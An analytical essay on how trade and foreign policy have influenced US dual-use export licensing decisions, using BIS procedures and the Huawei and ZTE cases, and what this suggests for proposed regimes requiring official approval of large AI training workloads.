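# Politics in dual-use export licensing and what it predicts for approving AI workloads

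## Export licences and the idea of approving AI jobs

Under dual-use export licensing, a government decides before a sale whether a seller may send sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge to a particular foreign buyer. Western governments have coordinated such controls since 1949. Several more recent proposals for limiting dangerous artificial intelligence would similarly require an authority to permit a large computing job before anyone ran it. Export licensing is the closest practice with a long record, and in that record trade and foreign policy have repeatedly influenced decisions that were meant to be about security. The question is at which step they did so, and whether they would do so again if officials had to approve AI jobs.

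### What a licence decides

Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*, counts an item as dual-use if it has civilian applications as well as military, terrorist, law-enforcement or weapons-of-mass-destruction ones. "Item" covers goods, software and technology, and technology includes any information needed to develop, produce or use an item. The controls can apply even when nothing crosses a border. A company that shows controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it, and the law also covers a transfer in which a foreign buyer puts an item to a new use in the same country.

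An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a named recipient for a stated use. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the Commerce Department issues these licences under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* bases an exporter's duties on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. An exporter can establish the first two largely from tables, since one list describes items by their technical parameters and a chart shows which destinations require a licence for them. The other three concern people and their intentions, and although lists of barred parties help, an exporter cannot look up what a buyer will do in the future.

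BIS acknowledges this trade-off. In its *General Information* on the regulations, it defends their great length by arguing that precise technical criteria let exporters work out their own position, whereas broader, more subjective criteria would leave them dependent on officials' interpretations. Only a small share of exports needs an application, so most trade never reaches an official. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, the bureau processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025, taking 62 days on average.

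Courts enforce most laws by punishing people who have broken them, but governments review sensitive exports in advance because punishment does little good once the item has gone. They can fine the seller, but they cannot get the item back, and the buyer is usually beyond the reach of their courts. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to ship $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. A conviction could bring up to 20 years in prison but would not recover any servers that arrived.

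Officials must judge an export before it happens, and they do much of this from documents. Of the 1,840 checks on foreign users that BIS completed in fiscal 2025, 54 came before a licence and 1,786 came after shipment. That is roughly two advance checks per thousand applications, based on a count of 30,500 applications that covers a slightly different year. Officials also have other material, including internal watch lists and classified information, but they are still mostly predicting what an unfamiliar user will do.

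### Who issues licences and who only agrees on lists

The US system is national, and its decisions on individual applications are binding. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) explains in *Export Controls* (2025), an audit for Congress, that the Departments of Defense, Energy and State review applications alongside BIS and make their own recommendations, with a procedure for settling disagreements. The aim is to manage the risks of sensitive exports while allowing legitimate trade. GAO adds that the government might refuse an item to an adversary but allow it to go to an ally, so the system treats countries unequally by design. BIS also maintains the Entity List of foreign organisations. Exports to these organisations need a licence, which BIS often refuses.

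The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a voluntary association of 48 governments that issues no licences. It grew out of India's nuclear test of 1974, which showed that a state could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. Its guidelines of 1978 cover items made especially for nuclear use. Guidelines for dual-use items followed in 1992, after Iraq, a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had bought uncontrolled dual-use goods and used them to build controlled ones. Participating governments adopt the guidelines by consensus, so any one of them can block a change, and then apply them through national law. In the United States, the Commerce Department handles the dual-use controls, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. Governments coordinate their decisions mainly by exchanging notices. A government that refuses a dual-use transfer tells the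 others, and they consult it before they approve such a transfer themselves.

The equivalent body for conventional weapons and related dual-use goods is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which 33 states founded in 1996 and which now has 42 members. It replaced CoCom, the committee through which Western states coordinated their Cold War embargo on the Soviet Union. The arrangement divides responsibilities much like the nuclear group does. According to its *About Us* page, members agree on control lists by consensus and report certain transfers and refusals to one another, but each state alone decides whether to allow a given transfer. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) links this national discretion to the arrangement's frequent use for both foreign policy and trade policy.

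Governments outside these groups make a harsher charge, that the groups work like a cartel and serve political and commercial interests. *Multilateral export controls*, an analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, calls this criticism unfair. But it also says that a geopolitical confrontation within the groups distorts their original goals, which supports much of the criticism about politics, though not about commerce.

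In export licensing, a government may let politics influence its decision on a single application, or a member of an export control group may use its veto to shape the lists and guidelines that everyone else applies.

### The proposal to approve AI jobs

Developers build and run the most advanced AI models in data centres that hold tens of thousands of AI chips, processors specialised for the arithmetic that AI needs. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, describe the jobs on these chips as workloads. The two most important kinds are training, which adjusts a model's numerical parameters until it performs well, and inference, which runs the trained model for users. The usual measure of a training job is its FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a four followed by 24 zeros.

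Workload approval means that an authority must permit an AI job before it runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements, four of which include approval by an authority before training. One of the four is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The draft, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and have authorities approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors to be kept in a monitored facility.

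The limit on chips and the limit on jobs support each other. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second in the number format that the draft uses, so 16 of them perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that speed a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes two years, and in practice longer, because chips rarely work at full speed. A secret run of the forbidden size on unmonitored chips would therefore be very slow. But a run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week, so near the lower threshold the approval system would depend a good deal on developers choosing to apply.

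As in export control, the reason for acting early is that recall is difficult later. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) contrasts emergency powers, which a government uses once a dangerous system exists, with approval rules, which aim to prevent the emergency by controlling training, the release of a model's parameters, and access to the model. A released model is even harder to recall than an exported machine, because anyone who holds a copy of the parameters can make more copies.

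Some designs would build the permission into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that could carry out a very large training run only with a cryptographic licence from an authority. The authority might grant the licence after an audit and could let it lapse if the developer broke a rule. According to the paper, a general rule built into every chip applies to everyone, so whoever sets it cannot easily exert arbitrary power over one developer, whereas a licence singles out a particular developer or device. An official could use a licence to restrict a developer who has cheated, but also to favour a friend.

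### Predicting misuse from an application

An official reviewing an export application and one reviewing an application to train a model both have to predict misuse from what the applicant has written. Both start with a measurable proxy for danger, either the item's technical parameters or the training job's FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls limits on large training runs an imprecise way to reduce risk. It expresses doubt that size will remain a good enough proxy, partly because some large runs may turn out to be safe when accompanied by a strong safety argument. If officials accept such arguments, they again have to judge the applicant.

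An authority approving AI jobs would also have few independent facts. Heim and colleagues conclude that a company renting out computing power can probably tell training from other work and count the operations. Without access to the customer's code and data, it cannot see what data was used for training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. An authority with no better access would know only the job's size, the customer's name and the declared purpose.

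Unlike an exported item, which leaves the territory, a job on monitored chips can be stopped partway through by the authority, so an accurate forecast matters less. But the forecast is also harder to make. Officials who license machine tools know fairly well what a weapons programme does with them, while nobody knows at what scale of training particularly dangerous abilities appear. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and set their thresholds low because of it.

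That ignorance matters for politics as well as for safety. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that US controls on AI chips drifted because policymakers never spelled out which misuse the controls were supposed to prevent. On its account, people who wanted to reverse the controls therefore faced no fixed standard of evidence, and the debate became a negotiation over business interests and competitiveness. This is one reading of one policy, and commercial pressure might have won even against a clear standard. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would apply at least as strongly to an authority that had to explain why one training run was dangerous and another was not.

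### Politicization and three signs of it

Politicization means that a security decision turns on something other than the risk posed by the item, the user or the use. Outsiders cannot observe an official's reasons. They can look for three signs in the public record:

- The decision changes while the facts about risk do not.
- Approval depends on an unrelated payment or concession.
- Officials treat like cases unlike.

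Each sign is evidence of politicization but not proof, because each has innocent explanations. A changed decision may rest on intelligence that the government cannot publish, or it may correct an earlier mistake. For example, according to the BIS annual report, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, and the bureau granted 16 new ones between April and December 2025. The bureau's current leadership describes the earlier practice as rubber-stamping, but a critic of that leadership could as easily suspect politics in the later refusals. These figures alone cannot show which view is right, because the first covers four years and the second nine months, and nobody can calculate a refusal rate without the number of applications.

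A payment or concession matters here only if it is unrelated to security. If a buyer accepts inspections or promises to guard the chips against theft, the concession lowers the risk and belongs in a security decision, but a promise to buy American soybeans doesn't belong because it has no effect on that risk. Many bargains include both kinds of concession, and the test is then whether officials would have approved the export on the security terms alone.

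Comparisons between cases are the easiest to get wrong. If an ally and an adversary order the same radar, their cases are not alike, because the users differ. Different outcomes are a sign of politics only when the item, user and use all match closely, and outsiders seldom have the files to show that. GAO found that even the departments that review applications alongside BIS did not have ready access to all the relevant information. One sign alone is therefore weak evidence, but two or three in the same case are much stronger if the government gives no security explanation.

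A politicized licensing decision can still be legal. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows restrictions that are necessary to "further significantly the foreign policy of the United States". It lists the defence industrial base, human rights and the promotion of democracy among the purposes of control, and directs the government to weigh the effect on the American economy before restricting exports. An official who refuses a licence for diplomatic reasons may therefore be acting as Congress intended.

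Foreign policy and politicization overlap but are not the same. If BIS refuses to license surveillance equipment for a police force because the force would use it against dissidents, the statute treats that as a foreign policy reason, but the refusal is not politicized because it is based on how the equipment would be used. If BIS refuses the same equipment because of how the country's government voted at the United Nations, the statute may still cover the refusal, but the decision is no longer based on risk. Such a refusal may still be wise, since a state has interests besides keeping dangerous goods out of the wrong hands. Anyone drafting a law on workload approval will have to decide whether the authority may refuse a job only because it is dangerous, or for the wider set of reasons that export law permits.

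## How the US Commerce Department decides a licence

Suppose an American company wants to sell a precision machine tool to a foreign factory, which could use it to make parts for aircraft or for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. BIS and three other departments may all want to review the application. Written procedures cover almost every step from application to decision, but at several steps officials have wide discretion, which they can use for political reasons as easily as for security ones.

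### What the law lets officials weigh

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows officials to consider foreign policy and the American economy. Under the Act's policy section, national security also depends on commercial success, because the country must keep its lead in science and manufacturing, and that lead "requires that United States persons are competitive in global markets". An official can therefore invoke national security to approve the machine tool, because the sale helps an American manufacturer, or to refuse it, because the tool might help a foreign army. The section permits controls "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" it lists. Those objectives often conflict and the section does not rank them, so officials have to decide how much weight to give each one.

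Under the U.S. Code's *Licensing* section, BIS must deny an export on one economic ground, that it would significantly harm the defence industrial base. Such harm includes the loss of American workers whose skills are needed to keep making something the Defense Department is likely to buy. If selling the machine tool would cause such harm, BIS would have to refuse even a completely trustworthy buyer. The refusal would protect security in a broad sense, but it would not be based on any risk posed by the item, the user or the use.

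Congress did rule out one consideration. The U.S. Code forbids any fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of an application.

### Who has to apply

Officials exercise discretion even before a company applies, because they decide which exports need a licence. They usually do this through a published rule, but BIS can also send an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a named company without a public rule. In August 2022, The Wire China reported, officials privately told Nvidia that it needed licences for two of its flagship AI chips, the A100 and the H100. The government did not publish general controls on such chips until October. The officials had good reason to hurry, since Nvidia was preparing for full production of the H100 and they wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. A public proposal would have given those companies time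 to stock up.

Because the letters are private, they are also hard to check. A rival that sells a similar chip may not have received one, and outsiders cannot compare the two cases unless the companies disclose what BIS told them.

The timing of published rules can also depend on diplomacy. In September 2025 BIS extended its licence requirements, on one day's notice, to foreign companies at least half owned by firms on certain restricted lists. It suspended the rule about a month later, after trade talks between President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, describe this as a departure from past practice, with export controls used as a bargaining chip. In an earlier case reported by The Wire China, Washington restricted exports of chip-design software in May 2025 in retaliation for Chinese limits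 on rare earths, and lifted the restriction in July after Beijing agreed to resume some sales.

Neither account mentions any change in the risk from the buyers, so both cases show the first sign of politicization. The software case also shows the second, because a shipment of rare earths does not make it safer for Chinese buyers to have the software.

### From filing to a recommendation

Under *Part 750*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules for processing applications, officials have nine days from registering the machine tool company's application to check the tool's classification, ask for missing information, and either decide the case themselves or refer it to other departments. Classification leaves the least room for politics, because the tool's precision either exceeds the limit on the control list or does not. Officials have much more latitude when they assess the end use,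 the reliability of each party and any available intelligence.

They also start from a review policy, such as case-by-case review or a presumption of denial, which is weaker than a ban. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Bill Requiring Commerce to Report Export License Application Information to Congress Proceeds* describes a perception in Congress that BIS had approved many applications for restricted companies in China and similar countries despite a presumption of denial. BIS can also change the policy, as it did for Huawei while the company stayed on the Entity List.

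If BIS refers the application, the Departments of Defense, Energy and State have 30 days to respond. Energy concentrates on nuclear proliferation, so it would ask about centrifuges, while Defense would ask about the factory's military customers. State considers both questions, along with regional stability, terrorism and sanctions. A department that recommends refusal must give its reasons and cite a basis in both the statute and the regulations. If a department sends nothing within 30 days, BIS treats it as having no objection. These rules favour approval, which is the usual result. In fiscal 2023 BIS approved 85% of the nearly 38,000 applications it processed, according to a Bloomberg investigation in TTNews, *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

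BIS writes reports on how far it can trust particular foreign buyers, but GAO found that it keeps them on a classified site that few staff in other departments can open. Energy officials told GAO that they did not always know a report existed. Some departments had recommended refusal simply to trigger the dispute procedure, because BIS shares more information at that stage. Anyone inferring motives from the files therefore can't assume that a department that recommended refusal thought the export was dangerous.

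BIS can also return an application without action, which leaves the company without a licence even though BIS has not denied one. The formal ground is an error or gap that officials could not resolve with the applicant, and they must say what it was. Officials largely decide how serious a gap must be to justify a return. The company may resubmit, but BIS treats this as a new application and restarts the processing time.

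### When the departments disagree

A disagreement moves the application into an escalation process with four levels. The time limits for the whole licensing procedure add up to 90 days, by which point BIS must have resolved the application or sent it to the President.

| Stage | Who decides | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS | 9 |
| Departmental review | Defense, Energy and State make recommendations | 30 |
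| Operating Committee | The chair, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints | 14 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | The departments, by majority vote | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide |
| Export Administration Review Board | The Secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, by majority vote | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide |
| President | The President | 5 to appeal, no limit on deciding |

Commerce has an advantage at the first level, the Operating Committee. The committee's chair hears the other departments but does not have to follow them, although the U.S. Code permits a majority vote on a few subjects, including emerging technology. A department that objects has five days to appeal, and a Senate-confirmed official must sign the appeal and cite its legal basis. Few machine-tool applications are important enough to justify a senior official's time. Commerce can be outvoted at the higher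 levels, but the people voting are more political. Cabinet secretaries answer directly to a president who may be negotiating a trade agreement with the buyer's country.

The other departments can still check Commerce's decisions. When officials revised the chip controls in 2023, Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to one it was already selling there. According to one of The Wire China's sources, the other three departments and the White House rejected the idea. That dispute concerned a rule rather than a single licence, but it involved the same departments. Whether they act as a check depends on their leaders being willing and able to press an objection. Robbins, Schmitz and Larson (2026) reported in *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* that in November 2026 Commerce was under scrutiny for clearing Chinese companies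 to handle Nvidia chips despite the concerns of cabinet officials and intelligence agencies.

### Conditions that BIS removed

BIS can attach conditions to a licence, so most disputes do not have to end in a yes or no. It might approve the machine tool on condition that the factory does not pass technical data to a sister plant in China. Reviewing officials told GAO that they put considerable effort into writing such conditions and consider them critical to security.

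GAO reported that BIS had sometimes removed these conditions without consulting the departments that recommended them. The Defense Department identified seven licences, for users in China, India, Singapore, Ukraine and elsewhere, that were missing conditions the Operating Committee had agreed to. Nobody had told Defense officials, who found out when they looked up the old licences as precedents for new applications.

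BIS replied that it had removed conditions from five of the seven licences because they did not comply with its 2014 memorandum. In three cases the conditions repeated assurances the exporter had already given, and in two they concerned items or uses outside the transaction. It said it had ultimately imposed conditions on the other two. Defense answered that both agencies' leaders agreed the memorandum gave BIS no right to act alone. BIS also said that since 2023 it had sent such conflicts to the dispute procedure instead of deleting the conditions. GAO was not convinced that this would solve the problem, because the procedure had already ended in Defense's seven cases. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation that BIS consult the departments first.

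The episode shows that one agency could quietly undo an agreement among four, and that the others learned of it by accident. An official who wanted to please a buyer's government could have done the same. None of this shows a political motive, though. BIS gave a technical explanation, and the seven licences were selected by an aggrieved department from a caseload of tens of thousands a year.

### Appeals and courts

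If BIS intends to refuse the licence, it must tell the company in writing, state the legal basis and name any changes that would make it reconsider. It must also give its specific reasons, as far as national security and foreign policy allow. The company has 20 days to respond before the refusal takes effect, and can appeal within 45 days of a final refusal.

Appeals go to the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under the bureau's *Part 756*, the under secretary decides "within a reasonable time" and gives written reasons, and the decision is final. Some decisions cannot be appealed, including a refusal to take a company off the Entity List. A licence normally lasts four years, but BIS may suspend or revoke it without notice.

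Courts offer little more, because the U.S. Code exempts export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions and usually requires agencies to invite comments on new rules. According to the National Academies, judicial review under the previous export control law was also available only in narrow circumstances, and was much easier to obtain for penalties than for administrative decisions. The usual justification is that judges are badly placed to second-guess intelligence about a foreign factory. That is a reasonable argument for deference, but it does not obviously justify so broad an exemption, since Part 756 already provides for showing a judge classified evidence in private.

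### Who may see the decisions

Outsiders cannot easily make up for the missing court review, because the law keeps applications, licences and the reasons for decisions confidential. Companies have a legitimate interest in this confidentiality, since an application can reveal a customer, a price and a product plan that would be useful to competitors. However, the Secretary of Commerce may release information after finding that doing so is in the national interest, so the department can publish cases that support its policy and withhold those that do not.

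Congress has better access. The chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee can ask for any file, and GAO can also see the files. The committee may not publish confidential material unless the full committee finds that withholding it harms the national interest. A minority member can therefore learn that BIS treated two similar buyers differently but be unable to say so in public.

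Since August 2025, Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) has required BIS to produce an annual report listing applications with the applicant, item, recipient, value and decision. The report covers only recipients that are both in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and on the Entity List or a similar list of military users (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The case details stay confidential, and the public may see only the totals.

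### The bureau in 2025 and 2026

The system was under strain before the change of administration in 2025. According to GAO, the part of BIS that handles applications and writes rules had 217 positions in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024. The annual number of applications it processed rose from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023.

Experienced staff then left in large numbers. Bloomberg found that nearly a fifth of those 218 employees had gone, including at least 15 licensing officers, and that ten of the 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025. The Wire China put the loss at 30% or more of the staff who worked on licences and export control policy. An official source told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked. The bureau planned to add 100 people by July 2026, but most of its new money was for enforcement.

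Decisions also moved to more senior officials. In February 2025 BIS gave many new applications the status "Hold Without Action" while James Rockas, then acting under secretary, led a review of them. Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* quotes a former senior official who complained to senators that staff were printing out applications on which all the departments had agreed, so that Rockas could decide them personally. The former official called this a direct violation of the 2018 Act. It may not have been, because the Act requires the other departments to take part but leaves the licensing procedure to the Secretary of Commerce. The hold is harder to reconcile with the 90-day limit, because Part 750 lists the events that suspend it, such as a check on the buyer or a consultation with another government, and a general policy review is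 not among them.

Several people told Bloomberg that the next under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, went further and insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence through a dedicated computer system, whereas his predecessors had rarely dealt with individual applications. When companies complained of delays, he reportedly told them to call him. The White House described the bureau's new approach as "nimble and hands-on" and presented it as an end to careless approvals. A person familiar with the bureau's operations confirmed that the administration had taken more control but denied that this had caused a backlog.

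A hands-on under secretary may catch a dangerous sale that routine review has missed and, unlike a licensing officer, is politically accountable. But the regulations also make the under secretary the judge of appeals. If the under secretary vetoes the export of a machine tool, the company can appeal only to the under secretary or to someone the under secretary chooses. Inviting companies to telephone also favours those whose calls get through, so two exporters with the same product and similar buyers may wait very different lengths of time.

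Applicants appear to have adapted to the administration's priorities. Timura and Toussaint, who practise export control law, suggest that exporters may obtain licences they could not get before by linking a sale to those priorities, such as the worldwide adoption of American AI technology. The advice of two lawyers suggests what experienced applicants think will help, but it does not prove that BIS decides this way.

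### Delay as an unrecorded refusal

Timura and Toussaint, citing Reuters, report that processing times reached their highest level in more than 30 years. The average was 62 days in 2025, according to BIS's annual report to Congress, compared with 38 in fiscal 2023. Congress had named 30 days as a goal in 2018. Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association reported an average of 76 days for chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom in the first half of 2025. This figure may cover unusually hard cases, since the official source told Bloomberg that chips for allies need a licence only if they could be used in missiles or if the buyer is on a restricted list.

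A long wait can have the same effect as a refusal. The foreign factory needs its machine tool by a certain date, and if no licence arrives it buys from someone else. The US company then has no reason to pursue its application. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) cites an August 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, a business group, in which 82% of firms with products held up in review said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. These firms want faster licences and so have a reason to stress the competition, but delays can lose orders whatever the exact share.

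A delay leaves much less of a record than a refusal. BIS has to justify a refusal in writing, and the company can appeal. While an application is pending, officials don't have to give the company reasons, and it has no refusal to appeal. The 90-day limit gives the company little protection, because Part 750 has no provision for automatic approval when BIS misses it. By contrast, the Defense Department's silence counts as consent after 30 days. If the company gives up, the lost sale isn't counted as a refusal, and the published approval rate may even improve.

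An official could use delay to block a sale for diplomatic reasons, but delay can also come from an overloaded office. The bureau's defenders say it processed fewer licences in 2025 because of a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% fall in applications. Those facts explain the lower output better than they explain the longer waits. Fewer applications should have shortened the queue, and the shutdown came in the autumn, after the chip companies had recorded their 76-day wait. Lost staff and personal review by senior officials are more likely causes of the waits.

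The long waits for allies also suggest a general bottleneck more than a campaign against particular countries. If the delays were deliberate, some buyers would wait much longer than others for the same kind of item. Average processing times cannot show that pattern, and even those have been slow to appear. The U.S. Code requires BIS to include processing times in a yearly report to Congress, but when Bloomberg published its investigation in 2026, BIS had not yet issued the fiscal 2024 report, which was due at the end of 2024.

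### Looking for politics in the numbers

A good statistical test would compare applications that match in item, user and use but come from countries with different relations with Washington. Researchers cannot see those files because of the confidentiality rules. Political scientists can study trade instead, as Matthew Fuhrmann did in a 2008 article in the *Journal of Peace Research* on what determines which countries receive dual-use exports.

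Trade figures can show whether friendly countries receive more goods, but they are a poor guide to why. An alliance makes political favouritism more likely, but even a licensing office that considered only risk would approve more machine tool sales to allies than to rivals. Allies are also often rich countries with large aerospace industries, which increases their demand. Trade figures also omit sales that BIS refused, sales that fell through while awaiting a decision and sales for which nobody applied for a licence. Political interference would do the most harm in those cases.

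A stronger study would follow the same buyers over time and test whether approvals rise after a summit or fall after a quarrel when nothing else about the buyers has changed. The report that Congress ordered in 2025 contains some of the necessary data, including the buyer's name, the decision and the application date. But it omits the decision date, so committee staff could not use it to calculate how long each applicant waited. It also omits buyers in allied countries, whom staff would need to compare with the Chinese buyers.

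## Huawei: changing the review policy behind one listing

Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, comes close to the kind of case such a study would need. BIS put the company on the Entity List in May 2019 and has kept it there, so officials have been judging sales to the same buyer for more than seven years. In that time they have told suppliers to expect refusal, promised them licences, approved tens of billions of dollars of sales, reportedly stopped granting approvals, and revoked some licences.

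### The listing and the Osaka summit

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the listing was based on a criminal indictment in which prosecutors accused Huawei of causing American goods, technology and banking services to reach Iran without a licence, and of deceiving the authorities about it. Gallagher (2022), in *U.S. Restrictions on Huawei Technologies*, a study for Congress, describes officials' broader, long-standing concern that China could use Huawei's equipment for espionage or sabotage. The indictment was about Huawei's past conduct and the espionage concern was about equipment it sold, so a licensing officer could not tell from either which American parts would be dangerous for Huawei to buy.

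When BIS listed Huawei, it required a licence for every item under its jurisdiction, with a presumption of denial. It soon issued a temporary general licence that let suppliers keep existing networks and phones working for 90 days, and it extended this licence several times. A committee of government departments can add a company to the list by majority vote, but it needs a unanimous vote to remove or modify an entry. The review policy is part of the entry, so one department should be able to block a formal softening of that policy.

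The first softening came instead from President Donald Trump, who met Xi Jinping in Osaka on 29 June 2019, six weeks after the listing. In *Tweets of June 29, 2019*, Trump (2019) announced that he would let American companies sell to Huawei "at the request of our High Tech companies and President Xi", and wrote that China would buy large amounts of American farm products. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported that Chinese official media did not confirm the purchases and said only that Trump hoped China would import more American goods.

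This episode shows two signs of politicization. The government changed its position although no new public information suggested that Huawei posed less risk, and it did so as part of a bargain over farm goods. The best defence of the change is that Trump limited it to sales that would not affect national security. If some sales were harmless, the blanket presumption of denial had been too broad and he was correcting it.

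That defence would be stronger if officials had explained which sales were harmless. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross promised licences where there was no threat to national security, but *Huawei Licenses* (Houck, 2019) noted in late July that neither the department nor BIS had given any guidance on what that meant. On 22 July the White House promised "timely licensing decisions" after Trump met the heads of seven technology companies. The same day, the Washington Post reported that Huawei had spent years building and maintaining mobile networks in North Korea, so the public evidence of risk was growing as the policy loosened.

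A year earlier, Trump had intervened for another Chinese telecommunications company, ZTE. ZTE had pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegal shipments to Iran, and in April 2018 BIS barred it from buying American goods for seven years because it had lied about disciplining the employees involved. ZTE soon halted its main operations. In May Trump announced that he was working with Xi to get the company back into business and had instructed the Commerce Department to make that happen. He mentioned lost jobs in China, the trade negotiations and his relationship with Xi. Under a settlement in June, ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its leadership and accepted BIS-chosen compliance monitors for ten years. BIS lifted the ban in July.

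ZTE's case concerned a penalty rather than a licence, and the settlement did serve security, because the monitors could watch for new violations. Huawei made no comparable public promise in Osaka. But in both cases the president justified leniency with reasons unrelated to whether the company could be trusted.

### The first licences

By November 2019 suppliers had filed "290-something requests", according to Ross (Fortune, 2019). An industry official cited in The Nation Thailand's *U.S. approves first licenses for tech sales to Huawei* (2019) said Commerce had approved about a quarter, was moving to deny another quarter and had not acted on the rest. The approvals were for consumer products, while the denial notices went to firms making components for communication networks, including 5G.

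The choice of products looks like a security judgement, because officials worried about Huawei's networks would have sorted the applications in much this way. Trade may have influenced when officials began approving sales, since the United States and China were negotiating a first-phase agreement and China had called relief for Huawei essential to any deal. Fifteen senators from both parties asked Trump to suspend the approvals and urged him not to use licences as leverage in the talks, according to FreightWaves' *Senators want Trump to halt export license approvals for Huawei*.

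Meanwhile the written policy had barely changed. When BIS listed another 38 Huawei affiliates in August 2020, it still applied a presumption of denial to them. Suppliers could not have judged their chances of getting a license well from the regulations alone.

### Chips made outside the United States

The listing at first left a large gap, because Huawei designed many of its own chips and paid foreign factories to make them, and American controls did not normally cover such chips. BIS closed the gap with the foreign direct product rule, under which a foreign-made item can need an American licence if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. BIS first applied a version of this rule to Huawei in May 2020 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020).

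The May version covered items that Huawei had designed or produced. A factory in Taiwan that used American machines would have needed a licence to make a Huawei-designed chip for Huawei, but another company could still sell Huawei a standard chip from the same factory. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Expands the Huawei Foreign Direct Product Rule* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the requirement that Huawei had designed the item in August. BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) extended the control to any such foreign item if the seller knew that it would go into a Huawei product or help to make one, or that Huawei was a party to the sale.

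BIS combined this expansion with a concession. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, officials would review foreign-made items for equipment below the 5G level, such as 4G phones, case by case. The 5G threshold gave suppliers a published technical criterion, which they had lacked since Osaka. It also matched the stated concern about Huawei's networks and shows little sign of politics.

The wider rule made many more sales depend on officials' judgement. Applications involving Chinese parties on the Entity List rose from five in 2018 to 1,751 in 2021, partly because BIS had to review consumer goods it had never controlled before.

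### Refusals in the last weeks of an administration

By January 2021 about 150 applications, worth $120 billion, were stuck because the departments could not agree. Another $280 billion of applications had not been processed. A Reuters report in TechCentral, based largely on anonymous sources, describes how the deadlock ended. Starting on 4 January, 16 days before Joe Biden took office, senior officials from the four departments met about half a dozen times. They drew up detailed guidance on which technologies could support 5G, denied most of the 150 applications and revoked eight existing licences. Kioxia, a Japanese maker of memory chips, was one of the companies affected.

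The report attributes the action partly to pressure from Corey Stewart, who wanted tougher policies towards China. The Commerce Department had hired him for the administration's last two months. The report mentions no new discovery about Huawei, so the approaching change of government explains the hurry better than a change in risk does.

The results look less political than the timing. The officials wrote a standard first and revoked the eight licences to match the new refusals, which was an effort to treat like cases alike. Stewart may also have sincerely believed that Huawei was more dangerous than his colleagues thought, and a decision based on that belief would still be about risk. But suppliers had waited many months for an answer, and the Semiconductor Industry Association had to ask its members whether they had received notices.

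The Biden administration kept the policy. In August 2021 Reuters reported that the administration had approved sales to Huawei of hundreds of millions of dollars of chips for car components such as video screens and sensors. Senator Marco Rubio, a Republican, called this a failure to protect national security. The Commerce Department replied that the policy "has not been eased or amended", according to Euronews (2021). The chips were less sophisticated than 5G technology, so the approvals fit the line the Trump administration drew in 2020 and, without more evidence, are a poor example of politicization.

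### What the approval figures measure

In October 2021 Michael McCaul, the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing figures from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for just over five months spanning both administrations. Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC* reports that BIS approved 113 of 169 applications involving Huawei, returned 48 without action and denied two, which leaves six unaccounted for. BIS later published wider totals in *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls*.

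| Applications | Number | Approved, by number | Approved, by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021 | 169 | 67% | 67% of $91 billion |
| All Chinese parties on the Entity List, 2021 | 1,751 | No figure given | 40% of $560 billion |
| All Chinese parties on the Entity List, 2018–2023 | 3,934 | 67% | 38% of $880 billion |

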